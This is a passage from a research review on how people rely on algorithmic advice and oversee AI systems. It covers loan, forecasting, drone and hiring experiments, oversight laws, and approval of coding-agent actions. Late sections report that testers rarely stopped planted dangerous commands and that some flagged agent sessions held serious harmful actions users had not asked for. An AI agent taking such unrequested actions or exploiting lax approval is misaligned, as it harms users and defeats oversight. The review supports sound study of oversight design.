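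The extra overreliance may come from the contradiction itself. People can easily overlook immediate advice on a screen full of other data. Delayed advice is the only new information, and people then have to answer the same question again, which may suggest to them that their first answer was wrong. People spent longer on contradictions, which shows that they notice them. The effect of contradiction would also explain why conditional advice led people both to correct more of their own mistakes and to give up more right answers. None of these experiments tested this idea directly. A test could ask some people to confirm their first answer without showing them any advice, and measure how often they change it.

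Expertise probably affects how people respond when an AI contradicts them. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment, who also answered first, switched in only 10% of the cases where the AI could have corrected them. Laypeople switched in 59% of such cases in the face-matching experiment and 48% in the student task. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is large and fits the lower agreement among the veterinary radiologists. With delayed advice, laypeople may therefore give up too many right answers, while specialists may keep too many wrong ones.

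## The right to adjust or overrule a recommendation

Besides deciding whether to delay the model's recommendation, a bank must decide what a loan officer may do with it. It can combine any rule on this with any timing. It might let the officer replace the model's estimate with any other figure, or change it by a few percentage points at most. It might let the officer overrule the model on up to ten files a month, or choose beforehand which facts the model weighs most heavily.

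Timing and authority probably work in different ways. An early recommendation can sway an officer even when the officer is free to ignore it. The right to adjust recommendations can matter before officers see any, because it may affect whether they agree to use the model.

### Why people might accept advice they can change

One possible reason is ownership, since people may think better of a result they helped to produce. If the model estimates a 60% chance of default and the officer changes it to 57%, the final figure is partly the officer's own work.

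A loan officer who knows that the model makes mistakes may also worry about being stuck with an obvious one, such as a 5% estimated risk of default for an applicant who has just lost their only customer. The right to correct such cases may make the model acceptable even if the officer rarely uses it.

Adjusting a recommendation may also help the user understand the model. To decide whether 60% is too high, the officer has to compare it with the accounts, and may learn what affects the model's output.

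These explanations lead to different predictions. If the right to adjust works as insurance against bad recommendations, it should matter more when the officer can make bigger corrections. A tiny change might be enough to create a sense of ownership. Better understanding should help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, while ownership could make them readier to accept both.

### Forecasting test scores

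In earlier experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the algorithm do better. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked whether people would tolerate a flawed algorithm if they could correct it.

In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, in percentiles. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants learned that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts.

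Before seeing any of the model's forecasts, most participants had to choose between using the model for all 20 students and relying entirely on their own forecasts. The groups differed in what participants who chose the model could do with its forecasts. The second study repeated the task online with 816 people and tighter limits.

| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, study 1 | Chose the model, study 2 |
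|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | – | 68% |
| Any change, but only to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

Another group in the first study did not have to choose. They saw the model's forecast for each student and could answer as they liked, which is ordinary immediate advice. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 in the group that could make no changes, where everyone forecast without seeing the model's figures. The model's forecasts apparently acted as an anchor.

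The results for the tightest limit are hard to explain as insurance. Moving every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would have reduced the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, leaving the bonus at 20 cents under the second study's payment rule. Yet people wanted this right almost as much as the right to move forecasts by 10 percentiles, and those who had it used only 1.3 of their 2 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it.

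Ownership fits this better, but the wording of the rule may also have mattered. To show they had understood, people in the strictest group had to type a sentence saying they could not change the model's estimates, while the other groups typed one about what they could change. Spelling out the ban may have provoked reactance, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of the ban.

In both studies, the groups that could make changes forecast more accurately than the group that could not, because more of their members used the model. Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups in the confidence people later expressed in the model. As with immediate advice, the design affected people's behavior much more clearly than their stated views.

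### Satisfaction and accuracy after feedback

People in the first two studies chose before they had seen the model make errors. The third study, with 818 people, tested whether the model's appeal would last. In a first round of ten forecasts, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and those with a limit were as satisfied as those without one.

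Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. In every group, more than 80% used the model in some form. Of the people who had been free to change the model's forecasts, 30% now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use them in the first round. Those who had been free to make changes also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. But the people who had to use the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they had not found out how hard the task was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the differences.

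| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model's forecasts, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

These figures compare people who chose different methods, so the methods may not be the only cause of the differences. However, people were randomly offered either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors. Without a limit, people moved further from the model's forecasts, which made their own forecasts worse.

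A right to adjust can therefore make the typical forecast by a user of the model less accurate and still help the group as a whole:

**average error = *u* × error with the model + (1 − *u*) × error without it**

Here *u* is the share of people who use the model. Suppose 40% of people would use a model they couldn't change and 70% would use one they could adjust freely. Using the errors in the table, allowing free adjustment would lower the average error from 22.0 to 21.5 percentiles. If everyone would have used the model anyway, letting them adjust it freely would raise the average error from 18.2 to about 20.3.

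Dietvorst and colleagues replicated the main result with a different forecasting task and found that people were just as insensitive to a limit on how many forecasts they could change. In another experiment, with 2,014 people, the advice came from either an algorithm or an earlier participant. A right to adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People apparently like to keep some control over any advice they know to be imperfect, whether or not it comes from an algorithm.

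### Adjustable recommendations and stated trust

In *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (2023), Westphal, Vössing and colleagues ran three experiments in which they gave some users *decision control*, the power to adjust the system's recommendations. They also tested explanations of the system's reasoning. Decision control raised users' trust, their sense of understanding the system and their compliance with its recommendations.

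People comply more when they can change a recommendation, perhaps because they lose little by starting from it and many then find no reason to change it. The gain in understanding is harder to interpret because Westphal and colleagues measured users' perceptions. A loan officer who can alter the model's estimate may feel familiar with the model without being any better at predicting its mistakes.

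Explanations had less consistent effects. They helped users follow the system's reasoning but also made the task more complex, and the benefit depended on how well a user could handle complex tasks. For some users, explanations may reduce trust and compliance. A bank that wants its officers to accept a model might therefore do better to let them edit its estimates than to add explanations to every file, though higher compliance would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

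### More use of the algorithm, less accurate forecasts

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, separated the two outcomes. They gave Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting task to 292 people in Switzerland, about half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich. Participants could not rely on their own forecasts alone. Before forecasting each block of five students, they chose between forecasts from the statistical model and forecasts from another person, knowing that both missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected human forecasts that were almost identical to the model's.

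Under full delegation, participants chose a source and its forecast became their answer. The 108 people in this group chose the algorithm 66% of the time, so they showed no sign of algorithm aversion. The other 184 people, who could change the forecast as much as they liked, chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often.

This partly replicates Dietvorst and colleagues' result, with an effect in the same direction but much smaller. Participants were offered a different choice, which probably explains much of the gap. In the experiment with 2,014 people, a right to adjust made human and algorithmic advice more attractive by similar amounts, so most of the effect should cancel out when both options are adjustable.

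People who could adjust the forecasts were also more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, compared with 41 under delegation) but slightly less accurate, missing by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4. Because the two sources were equally good, choosing the algorithm more often could not improve accuracy. The experiment therefore shows the accuracy lost through people's adjustments without the gain that Dietvorst and colleagues found, which came from drawing people away from their own, worse forecasts.

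Participants changed 63% of the forecasts. The average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged forecasts as zero. They changed the algorithm's forecasts as often as the other person's, but by slightly less.

People changed the worst forecasts less often and by less than the others, whereas an overseer meant to catch large errors should do the reverse. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of forecasts, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. People changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the rest. When they made a change, they moved the badly wrong forecasts by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

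This doesn't necessarily mean that people were careless. They saw the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback during the task. The model was often badly wrong because a student had done much better or worse than expected from those facts, and nothing on the screen could have revealed this. A loan officer may know more than the model, for example from a phone call with the applicant, but an officer who has only the model's inputs will probably struggle to recognise its worst errors.

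Participants still strongly favoured oversight. Asked how often a human should stay involved when algorithms make important decisions, they answered 75 on average on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and more than 30% answered 100. They may not have realised that their changes made the forecasts worse, or they may have valued human involvement enough to accept some loss of accuracy.

### Verification by someone else

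People may not need to exercise control themselves. A loan officer might take a recommendation more seriously after learning that a senior colleague had checked it. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of indirect control with giving users more influence over the AI.

In their online experiment, 181 people played team leaders and rated how well three fictional applicants suited a job. All four groups received delayed advice, which they could ignore, and Zysk and colleagues measured its weight:

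| What participants learned or could do | Mean weight of advice | *p*-value against the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's recommendation, with no additional control | 0.06 | – |
| Set the AI's priorities, such as work experience, beforehand | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| Learned that a colleague had used the AI to make the recommendation | 0.25 | 0.068 |
| Learned that an experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations | 0.33 | 0.011 |

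The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra control had no effect. Because Zysk and colleagues made four comparisons, they required a value below 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05. Only verification by a colleague met this threshold.

The verification and priority-setting groups had almost the same averages, 0.33 and 0.30, and a direct comparison between the priority-setting group and the two groups with a colleague found no significant difference. These results therefore don't show that verification works and setting priorities doesn't. All four averages were low, and they were imprecise because there were only three applicants per person.

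Verification by a colleague affects control, but the colleague's approval is also evidence that the advice is good, which gives people a reason to follow it even if they don't care who controls the system. The experiment included no wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether people would have checked less carefully after hearing that a colleague already had.

The AI's recommendations were fixed in advance, so the priorities that people set had no effect on them. Zysk and colleagues suggest this may have weakened the result for that group, since people might have noticed that their settings made no difference.

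### Helping to produce the recommendation

In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) let people contribute to the recommendation itself, in a task they could hardly do alone. The 28 participants judged an AI's identifications of 24 mostly uncommon birds. In a test beforehand, they had named fewer than one bird in five. The AI identified 15 of the 24 correctly.

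Each participant did three versions of the task, with eight birds in each. In the simplest version, they looked at the picture and clicked a button to see the AI's answer. In another, they first described at least three features of the bird, such as the colour of its wings. In the most collaborative version, the AI also suggested which features to describe. After seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they agreed, disagreed or weren't sure.

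People agreed with 34% of the answers when they only clicked the button, 50% when they described the bird themselves and 48% when the AI guided the description. After describing a bird, they took less than six seconds on average to judge the answer, compared with 7.5 seconds after clicking the button.

Describing the birds did not help people recognise the AI's mistakes. The published counts make it possible to compare right and wrong answers:

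| How people contributed | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Described the bird | 51% | 49% |
| Described features that the AI suggested | 47% | 50% |

People accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Compared with the button, both versions reduced underreliance, but the guided version significantly increased overreliance, and the other version showed a similar tendency. Gomez and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, which makes underreliance look higher than counting only clear refusals would. The results are consistent with involvement creating a sense of ownership without useful understanding.

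Stated trust did not differ significantly between the three versions, but people's sense of teamwork did. On a five-point scale, it rose from 2.36 with the button to 3.21 when people described the bird and 3.71 when the AI guided them. Three-quarters preferred the guided version for future use.

As in the hiring experiment, people's contributions had no effect on the recommendations, which Gomez and colleagues had fixed in advance. So people agreed more with an AI because they believed they had influenced it. This resembles the worry about pseudo-choices that Faas and colleagues raised with their drone experiment. A bank could make its model more acceptable to its officers by adding settings that do nothing, but the officers would then also accept more of the model's errors. Settings that feed an officer's knowledge into the model might improve the recommendations, but neither experiment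 tested this.

### Laws that require human oversight

Many governments rely on the right to overrule as a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, legislative proposals and guidance documents. Twenty of these restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does. Another fourteen emphasise that officials must have discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

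Green, who worked with Chen on the experiments about defendants and borrowers, argues that all three approaches assume an ability that people often lack. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem if they use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

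Documents that call for meaningful oversight typically expect officials to understand the algorithm and avoid depending on it. But explanations can make people accept more wrong recommendations, and Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues simulated human oversight in two experiments where people judged defendants, and found that wrong support from a supposed AI affected their judgments (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024).

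Green also objects that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a bad algorithm look safe. It also shifts blame from the people who bought the system to the people who operate it. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigators and insisted that the technology had not failed.

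Much of this evidence, however, comes from people with little chance of catching errors. Participants in the forecasting experiments were laypeople who knew nothing that the model didn't. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. Sele and Chugunova write in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, their summary on Oxford Law Blogs, that the balance between uptake and accuracy probably depends on the system's reliability and on the overseer's expertise and available information.

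Green also acknowledges a real case in which oversight worked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. Gomez and colleagues cite this evaluation alongside two other studies in which experienced users knew when to ignore wrong advice.

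Oversight can also serve purposes other than accuracy. An applicant refused a loan may want to put their case to a person who can listen, give reasons and take responsibility. This is a good argument for giving people someone to appeal to, but the appeal is worth little if that person can't recognise a mistake, and Green's point about blame still applies.

The reply shows that some people can oversee algorithms effectively, but that doesn't justify a law based on the assumption that all overseers can. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The agency could adopt the system only after public review and approval. Green doesn't propose letting algorithms decide alone. Oversight by the staff in Allegheny County might well meet the evidence requirement, while oversight by an official with only the algorithm's inputs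 and a few seconds per case probably would not.

A bank could apply the same test by comparing how often its officers overrule the model's correct and incorrect recommendations. Because the bank can't check whether its refusals were right, it could use old files with known outcomes and add some wrong recommendations on purpose.

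## Systems that decide and act on their own

A loan officer can overrule a model only if the bank waits for the officer's answer before acting. If the model sends decision letters to applicants itself, the officer may discover a wrong refusal only after the applicant has read it. There are several levels of autonomy between giving advice and acting fully independently, and they differ mainly in whether the system waits for the user to respond and what it tells the user afterwards.

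### From approval to full autonomy

Suppose the bank's model drafts sixty letters every morning. Under approval, also called consent, each letter waits until the officer clicks "send". Under a veto rule, each letter goes out at five o'clock unless the officer has stopped it. A system that reports afterwards sends the letters at once and gives the officer a list. If the system doesn't report at all, the officer hears about a letter only if someone complains.

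An officer who reads every draft in time has about the same power under approval as under a veto. The two rules come apart when the officer is ill, busy or bored:

| Arrangement | If the officer does nothing | How the officer can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The letter waits | Reject the draft |
| Veto | The letter goes out at the deadline | Stop it before the deadline |
| Action with a report | The letter has already gone | Write to the applicant again |
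| Action without a report | The letter has already gone | Write again, after finding out some other way |

An absent officer therefore delays decisions under approval and lets mistakes through under a veto. The last two arrangements also depend on whether the bank can undo the action. If the model wrongly refuses someone, the bank can apologize and make an offer, but it may never recover $20,000 paid to a fraudster.

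Approval protects the applicant only if the officer reads the draft. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) covers AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. If people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states. The paper lists evidence that could show whether approval works, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch wrong proposals that a tester plants and blocks before they can do harm.

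### Watching instead of deciding

Once the model acts on its own instead of advising, the officer's job changes from deciding about one applicant at a time to spotting rare mistakes among many correct decisions. This is harder when the automation has worked well for a long time, because people relax their monitoring before the first failure occurs, a tendency researchers call *complacency*.

The officer's evidence about the model changes as well. An officer who judges every file learns how often the model disagrees and can look into the reasons. An officer who only monitors has to go by results, and then only by the bad results that come to light:

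**apparent error rate = actual error rate × share of errors noticed**

Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of applicants. An officer who checks thoroughly and notices 80% of the errors sees an error rate of 8%. If the officer starts skimming and notices only 20%, the apparent rate falls to 2%. The model now seems more reliable, which gives the officer a reason to trust it more and check it even less.

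Some of the bank's errors are also much easier to notice than others. A borrower who defaults shows up in the accounts, but an applicant whom the model wrongly refused goes to another bank. Trust in an autonomous system can therefore stay high for years while its failures go unnoticed, then drop after a single visible one. The algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found suggests that trust can drop more than the error justifies.

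### Four drones and one operator

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, varied the level of autonomy while keeping the rest of the task nearly the same. Their 41 participants, most with little or no drone experience, each supervised four simulated drones searching a desert for soldiers. The drones flew themselves and photographed what they found. Each target then had to be labeled friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of a five-minute mission, the participant chose a road without enemies for a supply convoy.

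Each participant did one mission in each of four conditions, in varying order. In the manual condition, the drones offered no labels. In the advice condition, a message gave the drone's opinion, such as "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY", and the participant selected a label. In the consent condition, the drone had already selected the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone selected and confirmed the label itself, then reported it. The participant could change the label later, but had no set period to block it before it appeared on the map.

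The drones missed two targets per mission, and when they gave labels, they got two of 24 wrong. Participants knew to expect errors about one time in ten.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | "Veto" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
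| Perceived effectiveness, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Accuracy, workload and distress were significantly better with consent and "veto" than with advice or manual work, and consent and "veto" didn't differ significantly from each other. Advice brought almost no benefit over manual work because participants still had to look at each picture and enter an answer, so the drone's advice saved them little effort. But in the "veto" condition, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed.

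Rebensky and colleagues measured trust through a questionnaire and participants' behaviour. After each mission, participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the levels (*p* = 0.26). Participants could also take their own photographs if they thought a drone had overlooked something, and the researchers counted these as a sign of distrust. By this measure, distrust was highest when the drones only advised and second highest at the consent level.

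This result is fragile. The overall test, which covered both measures, just missed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.06). The reported *p*-value for the follow-up test on photographs is 0.039, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.05. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust or distrust scores were far from the average, and those may have been the people who reacted most strongly.

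Rebensky and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their wording. In the advice condition, a drone "thinks" that a target is an enemy, while in the consent condition it has "marked" the target as one. "Thinks" may have made participants wonder why the drone thought so and whether it was sure. The extra distrust could then come from the verb rather than from who made the decision.

Photographs are also a doubtful measure of distrust. The drones did miss targets, participants had been warned about this, and looking for the missed targets was part of their job. They found more of these targets at the advice and consent levels, where they also took the most photographs. The photographs may just as well reflect good monitoring, and the low number in the "veto" condition may reflect complacency.

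Participants were more negative about autonomy in their comments than in their ratings. One liked the "veto" condition least and complained of "not having any control and just reviewing". Another preferred to confirm each choice before the drone made it.

Other experiments with aircraft also favour leaving the last step to a person. In a drone study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), as Rebensky and colleagues summarise it, performance improved more when the drones needed a person's consent to act than under manual control or full autonomy. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) describes a flight task in which a computer located and identified targets but, under partial automation, the pilot still controlled the weapon's release. People tracked targets more accurately with either level of automation than under manual control. They responded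 faster to the monitoring part of the task under partial automation than under full automation, seemingly because having one decision left to make kept them more alert.

### When the automation fails

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) combined 18 experiments to find out what people gain and lose as automation increases. It ranked systems by *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine takes over later steps, such as choosing an action after analysing the information, or does more of any one step.

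A higher degree of automation improved performance and, less consistently, reduced workload when the automation worked, but people with more automation coped worse when it failed. They also had less *situation awareness*, an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Johnson (2025), writing about industrial work, describes the danger as being "out of the loop", where the person who has to take over no longer knows the state of the system.

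The losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. At the bank, this happens when the model outputs "decline" rather than "60% chance of default". An officer may therefore start to become less familiar with the files when the model begins to recommend decisions, long before it sends any letters.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model fails. Suppose full autonomy saves the bank 10 hours of work in a normal week but adds 200 hours in a week when the model fails and nobody understands why. If *f* is the share of weeks with a failure, the bank breaks even when 10 × (1 − *f*) = 200 × *f*, so *f* is about 4.8%, or one week in 21. Autonomy saves time overall if failures are less frequent than that. This calculation leaves out harm to the applicants and assumes that the bank knows *f*, which it may not if most failures go unnoticed.

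Jamieson and Skraaning, in a published exchange about levels of automation, question the method behind these conclusions. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems by degree of automation and ranked the results, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated how well the two rankings matched. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this can support inferences about the effects of automation. One weakness is that ranks discard the size of an effect. An experiment in which automation halved people's errors counts the same as one in which it prevented one error in fifty, as long as both differences were significant. A large effect in a small experiment may not be significant, and would then count as a tie. The direction of the trade-off is therefore probably more reliable than any estimate of its size. Trust wasn't among the four outcomes.

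### Handing over a decision and feeling in control

When people can choose how autonomous a system is, their choice seems to depend on the alternative. In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), people did a simple task with money at stake and could either decide for themselves or delegate. They kept control more often than would have maximised their earnings. Overconfidence didn't explain this, because the analysis accounted for how well they said they expected to do. They even seemed to know that control was costing them money.

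In *Rise of the Machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) studied a different choice, between delegating to an AI and delegating to another person. People preferred the AI, especially when the decision could lead to losses. These findings are compatible, because a loan officer may hate to give up a file but still prefer the model to a colleague if the file has to go to one of them. The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Sele and Chugunova are consistent with this, since people were more willing to reject another person's forecasts than their own. A high delegation rate can therefore reflect a low opinion of the alternative as much as trust in the AI.

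A system's autonomy also affects whether people feel that they caused an outcome, a feeling psychologists call the *sense of agency*. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) measured it in an aircraft supervision task with several autopilot settings. They asked people how much control they felt and also used an indirect measure, *intentional binding*, which is the tendency to perceive the interval between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it is. With more automation, this effect weakened, and people's reported sense of control changed with it.

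People can have a weaker sense of agency and still trust the system. An officer may think the model is excellent but feel that its letters have nothing to do with them. That could be a problem for the bank, because someone who feels no part in a decision has less reason to check it. Berberian and colleagues' experiment didn't test whether a weaker sense of agency leads people to check less.

### Does trust peak at a middle level?

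If manual work is tiring and full autonomy is unsettling, people might trust a system most at a level of automation in between. Wong and colleagues present this as a finding, writing that Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) reported an inverted-U relationship between trust and level of automation. Wong and colleagues conclude that doctors will find it easier to rely appropriately on systems that recommend and wait for approval than on ones that act unattended.

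The 2000 paper proposes dividing automation into four functions and offers designers a way to choose a level for each. It reports no experiment of its own that varied the level of automation and asked people how much they trusted it, so it doesn't show that people trust a middle level most. It recommends high automation for gathering and analysing information and lower automation for risky decisions, which may be why the idea of a good middle level is attributed to it. But that recommendation is about safety, and a safe level isn't necessarily the one people trust most.

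The drone experiment doesn't support an inverted U either. Questionnaire ratings of trust were about the same at every level of automation. If the photographs do show distrust, it was highest at the two middle levels, where an inverted U predicts the most trust. Perceived effectiveness was highest at consent, but lowest at advice, the other middle level. Both count as "moderate automation", so whether this result fits the theory depends on which one is picked.

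In tasks where approval takes one click and the system is right nine times in ten, people's performance or preference may well follow an inverted U as the system's autonomy increases. There is no reason to expect the peak to stay in the same place when the system is much more accurate or users have to approve a thousand recommendations a day.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

Software developers who use AI coding agents now routinely approve requests to run commands, delete files or install packages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required the user's approval before each action by default.

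Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because the approval rate, like an agreement rate, depends on how many requests should be approved, and most commands are probably harmless. The more important measure is the share of dangerous commands that users stop.

To test this, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replaced a permission request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user blocked 89% of the same commands.

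The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But the gap is very large. If real users are anywhere near as inattentive, an agent that asks permission for everything is close to autonomous, and its users still have the tedium of approving each action.

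In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. They were most careful about letting agents read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% said they often approved this too without close review.

Developers who carefully read the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among those who reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference wasn't significant. Reading the code doesn't make up for approving actions this way, because a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the developers kept or checked a log of what the agent had done.

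Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that those who gave an agent more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and didn't use more safeguards. The survey relied on self-reports, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true figures may be worse.

### Making people examine a plan

An agent can describe its plan and ask for approval once, instead of asking before every action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of such plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of these rejections may only mean that the user wanted something slightly different. But people can judge whether a plan fits what they asked for, while they may find it hard to tell whether a particular command is safe.

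Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about a plan help people notice when a convincing plan is wrong. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. They planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any error.

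Everyone first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

People asked to look for assumptions overlooked the fewest errors. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this question reduced overreliance most effectively, but its advantage was significant only over the what-if question, not over simply clicking "Proceed". The what-if group had the highest overreliance, so part of the difference may be because the what-if question distracted people.

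As published, a second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the first. In it, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were less than half the odds with no question (an odds ratio of 0.45). But people also did better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. Perhaps the analysis counted inaccurate answers as accurate and vice versa. If so, the assumptions question did beat having no question, and the evidence for it is stronger than the simpler tests suggest.

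Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, although it was associated with the most overreliance. The same mismatch between what people like and what protects them appeared with other cognitive forcing designs. Unlike in real approval, participants answered the questions after the AI had already written the draft, so nothing depended on their permission.

### Autonomy that grows with experience

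The best field data on how much freedom people give agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step as beginners to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

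This move from approving each step to monitoring the agent may be sensible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users supervise the agent as well as before. Users who have switched off approval requests can stop a bad step only by interrupting, so some interruptions replace refusals they would otherwise have made. And if the agent works for longer at a stretch, each turn offers more chances to interrupt it.

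In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users interrupted the agent in 3.5–5.2% of turns but pushed back on its work, for example by asking for a correction, after about 46% of their prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Most of these users seem to supervise an agent by letting it finish and then telling it what to fix. That works for clumsy code, but much less well for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its general interface for software developers were irreversible, though its own AI classified them.

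The rise from 20% to 40% measures reliance rather than trust, although Anthropic suggests a "steady accumulation of trust". People might stop approving each step because they have seen the agent succeed, but also because they are tired of being asked. The figures also compare newer users with more experienced ones, and people who disliked handing over control may have stopped using the agent long before their 750th session.

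Defaults make the figure even harder to interpret. When Anthropic collected these data, users who wanted fewer approval requests had to change a setting. In August 2026, it began turning the automated check on by default for new sessions on several plans, so most actions in those sessions go ahead without the user's approval. The share of sessions without step-by-step approval will have risen as a result, even if nobody's opinion of the agent changed.

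Anthropic has some evidence from agents' behavior on whether the trust is justified. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the safety systems would not have flagged sessions in which the harm went unnoticed.

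Some people also rely on agents that they don't trust. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also have more requests to deal with.

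## How the person, the task and experience change the effect

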